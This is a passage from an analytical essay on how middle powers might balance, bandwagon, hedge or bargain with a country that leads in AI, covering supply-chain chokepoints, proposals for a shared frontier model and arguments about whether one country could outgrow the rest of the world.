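If the leader's strength is 65, opposing it is futile whatever the others do. If its strength is 50, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other three to do. Suppose a state gets 10 if it helps defeat the leader, 4 if it joins a leader that wins, and 0 if it ends up on the losing side. If it is sure the other three will oppose the leader, it should oppose too, because 10 is better than 4. If it expects even one of them to join the leader, it should also join, because the opposition will lose anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where all four states oppose the leader and one where all four join it, although they all prefer the first.

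In practice, no government is sure what the others will do. If it thinks that each of the other three will independently oppose the leader with probability *p*, opposing is worth 10*p*³ on average and joining is worth 4, so opposing is better only if *p* is above about 74 percent. Against the leader of 25, which three states can beat, the threshold is only about 41 percent with the same payoffs. A coalition that could still beat the leader may therefore fail to form because its members don't trust each other enough.

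A leader of 50 can exploit this by bribing a single state. If it offers one of the four a reward worth 11 for joining, that state does better by accepting, no matter what the others do. The remaining three can then no longer win, so they join as well, for the ordinary reward of 4.

The ban on neutrality makes opposition look harder than it may be. If states could stay neutral, two opponents with a combined strength of 30 would be enough to beat the leader with a strength of 25, although beating the leader with a strength of 50 would still take all four. The model also assumes that countries' strengths add up, but four countries with mediocre AI would not together have excellent AI unless they could pool their chips and researchers.

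The United States after the Cold War was probably more like the leader of 50 than the leader of 65. *World Out of Balance* (2008), by Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, held that opposing it would long remain "prohibitively costly". But Simms's *Introduction* (2011), which opens a journal issue about that book, points out that the European Union, China and others together had easily enough economic power to balance the United States. They had no reason to organise, and none was confident that the rest would follow.

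Futility also gives a state no reason to help the leader, only a reason not to oppose it. Writing in the same issue, Voeten argues that states which cannot change the balance of power are free to pursue their short-term interests. In the early 1980s, facing a Soviet threat, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone them. In 2002 Gerhard Schröder faced no such threat and campaigned against the American war in Iraq. Walt likewise expects weaker states to find many small ways to obstruct a leader they dare not confront. If an AI leader relied on futility alone, its partners might sign its agreements but do little to carry them out.

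### The versions made for AI

*Diplomacy during AI takeoff*, an online essay, predicts that as it becomes more obvious who will build superintelligence first, countries will "flock to ally with the likely winner" to make their own disempowerment less likely. This is bandwagoning in the strict sense. The essay suggests that allies might demand to inspect every input to an American superintelligence and veto any that could be used against them. Or they might simply hope for mercy, which would give them a reason to flatter whoever seems likely to control the superintelligence. Most ways for countries to protect themselves require expertise in AI, so the essay says many might begin by setting up AI safety institutes.

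The prediction depends on governments agreeing about who will win. While the race looks close, some will back the United States and others China, and a government that has adopted one country's systems throughout its economy may be unable to switch. Italy chose wrongly in 1940, when it joined the side that looked stronger but became the weaker one after the United States entered the war.

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes deliberate alignment with either the United States or China as one of several routes a middle power could take in AI. The middle power commits fully to one superpower's technology and in return gets guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It saves the expense of developing its own systems or making several foreign ones work together. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for states that face acute threats, have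 limited technical capacity or are already close to a superpower.

Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres. The Emirates gave up the aim of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and huge investment in infrastructure. They could bargain because they had money, energy and a useful location. Their choice looks more like the search for gain that Schweller describes than the response to a threat that Walt describes, and it wasn't a surrender to superior force.

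Chatham House warns that a partner may have to accept standards that its own public dislikes, and that it loses access to the rival's technology and markets. If the superpower's priorities change, the partner has few options. Chatham House therefore advises governments to practise "informed dependence", which means getting the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, and keeping enough experts at home to test foreign systems and end the arrangement if necessary. This is sensible, but small states may struggle to get such terms, and a written guarantee of access only helps if the leader is willing to honour it. The American decision in June 2026 to block foreign use of Anthropic's newest models showed how quickly access can end.

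### The price of joining early

In the illustration, a leader of 50 would offer a lot for its first partner but has no need to offer the rest anything, which is the best argument for joining early. Chatham House similarly advises governments to use their energy, location and markets to win concessions at the moment they align.

Once a partner has rebuilt its economy around one supplier, it can no longer convincingly threaten to go elsewhere, so it depends on the leader's goodwill for everything it has not yet received. Italy entered the First World War on the Allied side in 1915 because it expected territory at Austria's expense. After the war, the Allies gave it, in Schweller's words, "a loser's share".

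Waiting is also risky, because an AI leader may stop needing partners. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, considers a future in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States produces, for example, 99 percent of the world's output. Davidson advises democratic middle powers to use the leverage they have because the United States needs them to beat China. Their help is valuable while it is still unclear which country will build superintelligence first, but they will have much less to offer once the race is decided.

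One problem with the prediction that countries will flock to the likely winner is that they would be joining once the outcome was obvious, when the leader would have least reason to grant them inspection rights or a veto. A government that understood this would negotiate while the race was still close and ask for benefits that the leader could not withdraw later. Chips installed on its own territory or a copy of a model's parameters would be worth more to it than a subscription to the model. It would also try to contribute something the leader needs continuously, such as electricity, because a large payment at the start would give it less influence later.

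### Whether distance still reassures

Distance from the United States has long reassured its allies. Walt quotes a European diplomat who said, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." A dominant European state would be close to the others, while the United States was strong enough to help and too far away to take over. AI weakens this reassurance because it lets a state do harm from across an ocean.

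If AI makes distance less important, that will matter least for Japan and India. AI extends China's reach too, and China will still have its army and missiles nearby. Japan and India may come to fear both China and the United States more, but they would still have more to fear from China. Germany could change its view of which country is the greater threat. Germans could live with American power largely because the United States was far away, so they would pay more attention to American intentions if distance mattered less. But they would also pay more attention to China for the same reason, so Germany would not necessarily change sides.

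In Wohlforth's theory, a leader that can reach everyone is more like a neighbour, and it needs a larger margin before the others give up opposing it. In the illustration, if AI makes life under the leader less tolerable, so that joining a leader of 50 is worth only 2 instead of 4, a state needs about 58 percent confidence in each of the others before it will oppose the leader, down from 74 percent. Wohlforth thought that American predominance would have survived even if the United States had been in Eurasia. But he was writing about a country that led in almost everything, and its lead over China today is much narrower outside AI.

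Distance hardly affects what partners can hope to gain from siding with the leader. A ministry in Berlin can use a model that runs in Texas about as easily as an office in Dallas can, so AI makes it easier for a leader to reward distant partners. As the ocean offers less protection, the United States may have to rely more on such rewards to keep its European allies.

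## The view that middle powers will bargain and keep a second option

If the United States has to reward its partners to keep them, the partners can bargain over the reward. Writers on middle powers mostly expect them to do this and to keep another supplier available in case the reward stops. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026) gives the example of Kazakhstan, which benefits from both American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets such countries the modest aim of working together to preserve some choice between the United States and China.

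### Hedging as insurance

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, treats hedging as insurance. A government doesn't know which country's AI will turn out better, whose technical standards will spread or which power will be the safer partner. These questions are harder to judge for AI than for most technologies, because neither the United States nor China can verify what the other's systems can do. An early choice is also expensive to undo, since a country that adopts one side's standards rebuilds its supply chains and rewrites its regulations to fit them. A government that delays the choice has to maintain two sets of relationships, but it can still change course.

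Tran's main example is South Korea, the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but its security depends on the United States. In 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in 2023 it tightened the rules. The restrictions threatened the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, Korea's two big chipmakers. The Korean government negotiated waivers that let the two companies keep sending American equipment to these factories without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they gave the companies time to see how the rivalry developed before moving billions of dollars of investment.

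The waivers depended on American goodwill. In August 2025 the US government said it would end them, and it later offered approval for one year at a time. Korea was also in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's scheme for rationing exports of AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped the scheme in May 2025. Korea has meanwhile hedged by planning a fund of 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion) that would support, among other things, AI models from Korean companies such as LG and Naver.

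Other countries can hedge more easily than Korea. Singapore's strengths are in data centres, undersea cables and rules for AI, so it can work with the United States on one project and China on another. It could end either project more easily than Korea could move a chip factory. India joins American-led technology groups and also speaks for poorer countries in negotiations over AI rules. Tran does not claim that any of the three governments planned all of this. A country that depends on both powers will look as if it is hedging whether or not it has a strategy, so it is hard to prove that the hedging is deliberate.

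Suppose that losing access to American AI would cost a country $100 billion, that a second supplier would reduce the loss to $40 billion, and that keeping this supplier ready costs $6 billion. If the chance of losing access is 20 percent, the country's expected cost is $20 billion without the second supplier and $14 billion with it (0.2 × 40 + 6), so the second supplier is worth having. But hedging may annoy the United States and make a cut-off more likely. If it raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected cost with the second supplier is $18 billion, and hedging is still worthwhile. At 40 percent it is $22 billion, and the country would do better to rely on the United States alone.

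It therefore makes sense to begin with insurance that doesn't alarm the leader. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has written much of the recent work on middle powers and AI. His *Import Imperatives* recommends a mix of home-grown models somewhat below the frontier and several separate deals to import the best ones. Several import deals protect a country if one company fails or raises its prices, but not if all the suppliers are American and the US government stops them all at once.

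### What the leader needs from its partners

A second supplier limits the damage if the leader cuts off a country's access, but the country can also try to make sure that a cut-off would harm the leader. The best way to do this is to hold a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace. American partners hold several.

| What partners supply | Partners' share of the market | Time the United States would need to replace it |
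|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits on chips with light | 100 percent of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips | 8 to 15 years |
| Taiwanese chip fabrication | About 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and 70 percent of all revenue from contract chipmaking | 4 to 5 years for one plant, perhaps 10 for most of the output |
| Korean memory | More than 60 percent of all memory chips, and about 80 percent of the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors | 4 to 6 years |
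| Japanese equipment and materials | About 90 percent of advanced photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) and of the machines that apply them, and half of silicon wafers | 3 to 10 years, depending on the product |
| Energy for data centres | No dominant supplier; countries other than the United States and China used about 30 percent of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 | 1 to 5 years |

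The shares are approximate and mostly for 2025. Tran gives the figure for all Korean memory. The replacement times are rough estimates based on how long similar projects have taken, and assume the original supplier stops helping.

The lithography estimate is long because the Dutch company ASML, which makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines, took about 13 years to go from its first prototypes in 2006 to mass production of chips. China, which has never been able to buy one of the machines, reportedly had a prototype by 2025 that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips. The United States would start from a better position because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source.

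The best guide to how long it would take to replace Taiwanese chip fabrication is the Arizona plant that the Taiwanese company TSMC announced in May 2020. Even with TSMC's full help and expertise, the plant took more than four years to begin mass production, in late 2024. Memory should be easier to replace because an American company, Micron, already makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Korea doesn't. But Micron would still need years to build enough factories.

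In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then spent heavily on finding substitutes. Three years later South Korea still bought about three quarters of its photoresists, one of the three, from Japan, down from more than nine tenths.

Energy is the weakest chokepoint. The United States has plenty of natural gas, and companies can install gas turbines beside a data centre in a year or two, although a large new power station or grid connection often takes five years. A country with spare electricity, such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates, can therefore save an American company time, but the company could eventually get the electricity at home.

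These chokepoints would take a long time to replace, but they are still not easy to use. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chipmakers would go on using the ones they have, and the United States might not run short of chips for a year or more. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would hurt sooner. Stopping chip exports from Taiwan would hurt almost at once, though American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. A leader that expected to build superintelligence within a year could probably ignore a halt in lithography sales, but one that expected to need five years could not ignore any of the chokepoints, except perhaps energy.

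The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government can restrict their sale, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. A supplier that cut off the United States would lose its largest customer for advanced chips and perhaps its protector. These chokepoints seem much more useful for deterring the leader from cutting off access than for forcing it to grant new privileges.

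Chatham House advises countries without an obvious chokepoint to look for one. A government should audit its supply chains, invest in one or two specialities rather than many, and give itself the power to block foreign takeovers of important companies. It can then offer those specialities to a frontier AI company in exchange for long-term access to models or compute. But a company can only promise what its own government allows, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed.

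### Four worlds a middle power might face

How much any of this matters depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) bases its advice on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top systems are than free or inexpensive substitutes. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible scenarios.

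In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. More compute brings dramatic gains, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one). The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China. It then has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best systems, especially those with military uses. A middle power's best option is a position in the supply chain, or some other tie, that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

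"Transform or Die" appears to be the world where progress is fast but cheap systems stay close to the best ones. Access is then a small problem, because anyone can download one of these cheap systems. The danger is economic upheaval, so the best strategy would be to reorganise companies and public services quickly. Leicht's suggestion in a June 2026 interview with Reed fits this world. Leicht thinks governments should make labour markets more flexible, although they will want to protect jobs by making it harder to dismiss people. With such protection, workers stay in jobs that AI does better until foreign competitors ruin their employers.

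"Tiered Access" suggests slow progress with a large gap. The leader can limit its best systems to a top tier of countries, and a country's first aim should be to qualify for that tier. Slow progress also gives other countries time to negotiate or to build a frontier model of their own.

In the remaining scenario, progress is slow and the gap is small, which matches "Adopt for Advantage". Good AI is cheap and widely available, and countries gain by using it better than others do. Leicht and Ball (2026) think in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete at this and even lead, by bringing frontier AI into their governments and economies. Building their own models would add little.

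Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that the variables are linked, since progress that relies on huge amounts of compute may be fast and also favour the leader. The world may also move from one of the four scenarios to another. They conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every case, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how important they would become.

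At the end of 2026 progress is fast, but the size of the gap depends on the task. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American ones. But the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a significant gap in finding software flaws. A country's finance ministry may therefore be in "Transform or Die" while its intelligence service is in "Chokepoint World". This favours using cheap models for ordinary work and saving bargaining power for the few systems that the country's security depends on.

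### Leicht's case for mutual dependence

Some governments want to manage their dependence on the United States and also make the United States depend on them. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht discusses an American initiative from December 2025 that offers allies AI in exchange for chips, minerals and manufacturing. Leicht argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept the Western alliance steady through changes of government, and that an alliance would be more reliable if the United States lost something it needed whenever it cut an ally off. This arrangement would promise allies less than the old one did, but it would survive a hostile president as long as allies kept producing what the United States wanted.

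This plan assumes that AI will leave the United States short of something. Leicht expects shortages in whatever turns ideas into products. A cancer drug designed by AI still needs people to test it and a plant to make it, and a new robot design is worth little without a factory. China is very good at building factories, so the United States would need German, Japanese and Korean industry to keep up. Leicht also thinks voters will accept this plan more easily than a plan to build AI models, because it asks countries to keep doing what they already do well.

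The United States is trying to bring the same industries home. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona. Leicht thinks this could spoil the bargain in two ways. Allies may refuse to invest in supplying the United States if they expect to lose their access once it no longer needs them. They may also fear that close cooperation will teach American companies to replace them. If ASML helped the United States make its own lithography machines, for example, the Netherlands would lose the advantage it was bargaining with. This has already happened to European machinery makers in China, where local companies learned to copy the machines they had been importing. Raw materials are safer because the deposits can't be moved.

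Leicht also sees a difficulty in expanding these deals, which are still small. Governments can sign an agreement that affects 1 percent of the economy without much public attention, but they would find it far harder to defend one that affected 20 percent, particularly if voters disliked both AI and the United States.

### Caffarra's charge of capture

In a later essay, *Alliance Engine*, Leicht extends the argument to "industrial AI". American companies would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply the factories, data and expertise. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who has worked on competition cases, attacks this idea in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She asks who will control the combined system once the factory runs on the model. If an American company does, Europe will have extended its dependence from cloud services to its factories.

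Caffarra (2026) argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that the party with more bargaining power takes most of the profit, and that bargaining power depends on what each party could do without the other. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around one model has no alternative supplier. A contract won't protect it for long, because circumstances change and such contracts can almost never be enforced over the long term. The model would also take in the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins, and Caffarra sees no reason to trust that this information would all stay in Europe. European companies accepted similar promises from American search engines and app stores, then found that the platforms set the terms.

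A simple bargaining model helps show where Leicht and Caffarra differ. Suppose an ally and the United States can produce 100 together. Each has a fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. Each receives its fallback, and the two split the rest equally, a rule economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

| Situation | Ally's fallback | US fallback | Ally gets | United States gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
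| Before they integrate | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the ally becomes dependent | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Both become dependent | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| The ally is dependent and the United States has rebuilt the industry at home | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |

Caffarra expects only the ally to become dependent, while Leicht's plan works only if both sides do. Caffarra is probably right about a single factory and its AI supplier. If the relationship ended, the supplier would lose a customer, but the factory might have to stop production. Leicht's argument is stronger for chips, because the United States as a whole would struggle to replace ASML or TSMC within five years. European factories therefore seem to provide much less leverage than the AI chip supply chain.

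A manufacturer can design its systems to run on several models and keep an open-weight one on its own hardware, so integration need not leave it without an alternative, as Caffarra assumes. Caffarra's own evidence supports this option, since she notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap and that European companies are adopting them. This fallback would cost money and perform somewhat worse, but it would stop the American supplier from dictating terms. Caffarra wants Europe to go further and build its own infrastructure, which would give it a stronger fallback but take longer and cost more.

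### Forethought's threat to turn to China

Davidson, whose plan the research group Forethought published, agrees with Caffarra that alternatives are important but looks to China for them. The plan is for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of the European Union. They would supply chips and support American foreign policy. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If the United States refused, they would be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

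Davidson suggests several other ways to make access harder to withdraw. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also help the companies in disputes with their own government. They could invest heavily in those companies once they go public. They could use so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the seller. A later, more extreme measure would be kill switches on American data centres. If all this failed, in the plan's second stage middle powers would demand a superintelligence built to refuse to help crush other countries.

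Caffarra's objection applies to the advice to use more AI. An American company that lost its British customers might lose 5% of its revenue, while Britain might lose the systems that ran its hospitals and banks. Heavy use would strengthen Britain's position only if the country could switch suppliers quickly.

Davidson argues, optimistically, that access might be enough, because AI has to be combined with factories, workers, trusted brands and expert knowledge to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies keeps prices low, much of the gain should go to those who supply these other inputs. Middle powers could then stay prosperous without building frontier models, and Davidson advises them not to try. But a single dominant AI company could charge far more, and AI that ran robots might replace many of the workers and experts.

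In the bargaining model, an alternative in China that raised the ally's fallback from 30 to 40 would raise its share from 50 to 55, even if the ally never used it. But the threat to turn to China has to be believable. Japan and Taiwan fear China far more than they fear the United States, so few people in Washington would believe that either would supply China with advanced chips. A Dutch threat is more plausible because China is far away. But carrying it out would help a country whose trade sustains Russia's war economy, and the United States would use its control over American parts to block the sales.

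A threat can work even if an ally is unlikely to carry it out. Much of the American lead in compute depends on China's lack of advanced lithography machines, so a 5 percent chance that the ally would sell them to China might worry an American president more than the loss of several other privileges. But the threat might equally lead the president to punish the ally, or to speed up the effort to manage without it. The insurance problem described earlier is most severe here, because a public threat to supply the leader's main rival is the form of hedging most likely to provoke the leader.

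A middle power could more easily threaten to buy from China than to sell to it. A European government, for example, could adopt Chinese open-weight models, which would take customers from the United States without giving China any chips. But that government would still have no good substitute for American models in security work.

Davidson also asks whether the world would be better off with strong middle powers. They would give some protection if the American political system failed, and they might press both superpowers to slow reckless AI development. But more centres of power could mean more wars, fiercer competition and weaker control over technologies that favour attackers, such as biological weapons.

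### A shared frontier model

A country with its own frontier AI would not have to bargain for anyone else's. No middle power could easily afford to build it alone, so several proposals call for middle powers to pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that states without frontier models or the compute to train them must choose between dependency and weakness. The European Union has only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, but the blueprint counts it among the "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could challenge the American and Chinese position if they combined their compute and researchers. It estimates that their existing, planned and attainable compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models within the next few years. They would probably need to invest much more to keep up after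 that.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, but describes the figures as informed guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips, and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including packages to attract researchers from American companies | 65 |
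| Buying existing AI companies, their data and their teams | 25 |
| Renting compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Spending $125 billion a year would be expensive but affordable for them, at about half a percent of their combined annual output. Leicht thinks the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch. In the interview with Reed, Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that began in December 2026 would already cost about $600 billion.

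Getting American technology may be harder than raising the money. The project would have to buy its chips from the American company Nvidia, and the US government could forbid the sale. It would also need American coding agents at the start, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would stop supplying lithography machines and other materials if the United States stopped the chips. Nvidia needs those supplies to stay in business, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the US government on the coalition's behalf. Leicht admits that this plan is very risky. It would also weaken the coalition's bargaining position, since a country that has threatened to withhold its machines to protect the project can't easily offer them in exchange for access.

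The United States could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence with European governments and Ukraine. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic about such ambitions in general, and argues that rapid progress in AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes a cheaper and slightly less ambitious proposal, that middle powers pool their money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. This is meant to keep the market competitive, so that American companies could not charge whatever they liked. Leicht dismisses this kind of project as an answer to a cut-off in access. If the United States withholds its best systems and those systems are decisive, second-best ones won't help much, and followers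 will find it harder to imitate models they can't see. If access stays open, countries can import the best systems.

That argument seems too strict because it leaves out the intermediate cases, where access is usually open but a government worries about prices or sudden interruptions. In the insurance example, the second supplier was worth having even though it covered only 60 percent of the loss. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj makes the related complaint that setting the price at $500 billion, with nothing smaller worth attempting, may become an argument for doing nothing. Leicht doubts that governments will spend that much, and still considers mutual dependence the best realistic option.

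Even governments that agreed to pay would be tempted to leave. Suppose six members split a $500 billion cost equally, paying about $83 billion each. The United States then offers one of them guaranteed access to its models and large investments in data centres. If that member accepts, the other five must pay $100 billion each, which gives each of them a stronger reason to leave. If a second member leaves, each share rises to $125 billion. Leicht thinks Britain would be an obvious target for such an offer, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend heavily on American protection. To keep members from leaving, Leicht would have them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, with no way to take them back.

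The same temptation weakens joint use of the chokepoints. If Korea withheld memory chips while the United States offered Japan better access for continuing to supply materials, Japan would gain from Korea's sacrifice. The Netherlands is the main exception, since it could stop sales of the most advanced lithography machines by itself. But it would then face American retaliation alone, unless its neighbours had agreed beforehand to share the losses.

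## Whether the leader would seek allies or go alone

Middle powers can bargain with a leading state only if it wants something from them. If the leader could build the best AI, run it and defend itself without help, it would have no reason to offer partners anything and little to fear from losing them. Writers on AI strategy disagree about how close a state could come to that self-sufficiency, and therefore about whether a leader should seek allies.

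### The attractions of going alone

A leader that goes alone avoids the risk that its secrets will be stolen from allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that China could match American AI by stealing it. Some of the most valuable secrets are general methods, such as a better model design, that one person could explain to another in an hour-long call. A spy who copied a model's parameters would have the finished system. Aschenbrenner wants the few hundred people who do the core research to work in a secure facility, under strict vetting and constant monitoring. One government could perhaps manage this at home. An alliance would have to manage it in every member state that held the secrets, because a thief could target the one with the weakest security.

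Allies also limit what the leader may do. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Under a similar promise about AI, the United States might have to ask London before it sabotaged a rival's training run. Aschenbrenner expects the last stage of the race to force life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence. For example, a president might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months after a worrying safety test, just as intelligence reports suggested that China was catching up. He uses the need for such decisions to argue for putting the government in charge, but it is also a reason to involve as few governments as possible.

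Above all, the leader may expect that it will soon need no allies. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops as the American-led coalition, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. An ally's ordinary tanks and aircraft would then add almost nothing. But the example also partly supports seeking allies, because the United States fought that war from bases in Saudi Arabia and partly with Japanese and German money.

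### How one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might also stop needing others. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could grow until all the others hardly mattered, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader.

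Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. AGI and robots could change this by letting a country turn output directly into more labour. It could build chips and robots, put them to work, and spend the proceeds on more chips and robots. A bigger economy could build more of them, so it would also grow at a faster rate. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

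Suppose an economy of size *Y* grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = 0.05*Y*², with time in years. Dividing by *Y* gives its growth rate, 0.05*Y*, so an economy of size 2 initially grows at 10 percent a year and one of size 1 at 5 percent. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − 0.05*Y*₀*t*) after *t* years.

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's size | Laggard's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
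|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 1.3 | 7% | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 100% | 1.8 | 9% | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1,000% | 2.0 | 10% | 99% |

With equal, constant growth rates, the leader's share would have stayed at 67 percent. Under the equation, the leader's economy becomes infinite in year 10, so the equation must stop holding before then, as energy, land or something else runs short. But the argument requires only that growth become very fast for a while. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years, and suspects that at the limits of technology it could double in weeks.

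The laggard reaches a size of 2 in year 10 and would reach 20 in year 19, always exactly ten years behind the leader. Its share still collapses, because the leader achieves more and more in each of those ten years.

The example leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times as large as the American one and would outgrow it for the same reason. To outgrow the world alone, a country must first produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks AI could bring the United States to about 70 percent, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share that starts at a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.

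A group of countries can pass the halfway mark more easily than one country can, and the United States and its allies together have already passed it. The outgrowth argument therefore supports a coalition at least as well as it supports going alone.

Going alone would also be difficult because no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every economy to a third of its size. In the worked example, this would reduce the leader in year 9 from 20 to 6.7, its size in year 7, setting it back two years. The laggard would fall from 1.8 to 0.6 and need 22 years to recover. A fast-growing leader could withstand a trade war that its partners could not, and might get the terms it wanted just by threatening one. But this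 assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. A leader that depended on imported chips could lose much more than a laggard that used few of them.

Even a huge economic lead might be temporary, because the leader would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming the solar system's resources while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

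### Whether the others could keep up by copying

Davidson's main reservation is that laggards can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century because they could adopt methods others had already developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question. Davidson thinks that even this graph made similar models much easier to build. Selling access to a model also opens it to distillation, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

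The US government could try to stop this, but it would have to forbid many profitable sales. The country would become poorer to gain a larger share of a smaller world economy. Its AI companies would object, and so would many Americans who didn't want to shut out other democracies. Much of the work would also happen in foreign factories. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build the next generation there.

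Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely attempt would come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy might also try.

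Automated research might leak less than human research. Methods spread today when researchers change jobs, publish papers or talk to friends at other companies, and an AI system does none of this unless someone lets it. A laboratory could also keep its best system for internal use, so outsiders would have no outputs to copy. Davidson adds that American companies could tell their AIs not to help foreign firms copy new technologies.

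But automation also puts much more of the leader's knowledge in one place. Aschenbrenner points out that a country which stole an automated AI researcher could start its own rapid research programme at once, and might go faster than the leader if it took less care over safety. Leaks would probably become rarer, but the leader could lose its whole advantage through a single one.

Some knowledge spreads through ordinary use of the technology. When a company repairs a flaw in its software, attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, describe a test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If the leader used superior AI to fix the world's software,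 it could unintentionally help states with weaker AI attack anyone slow to install the fixes.

### How far the followers trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each major open-weight model trailed closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

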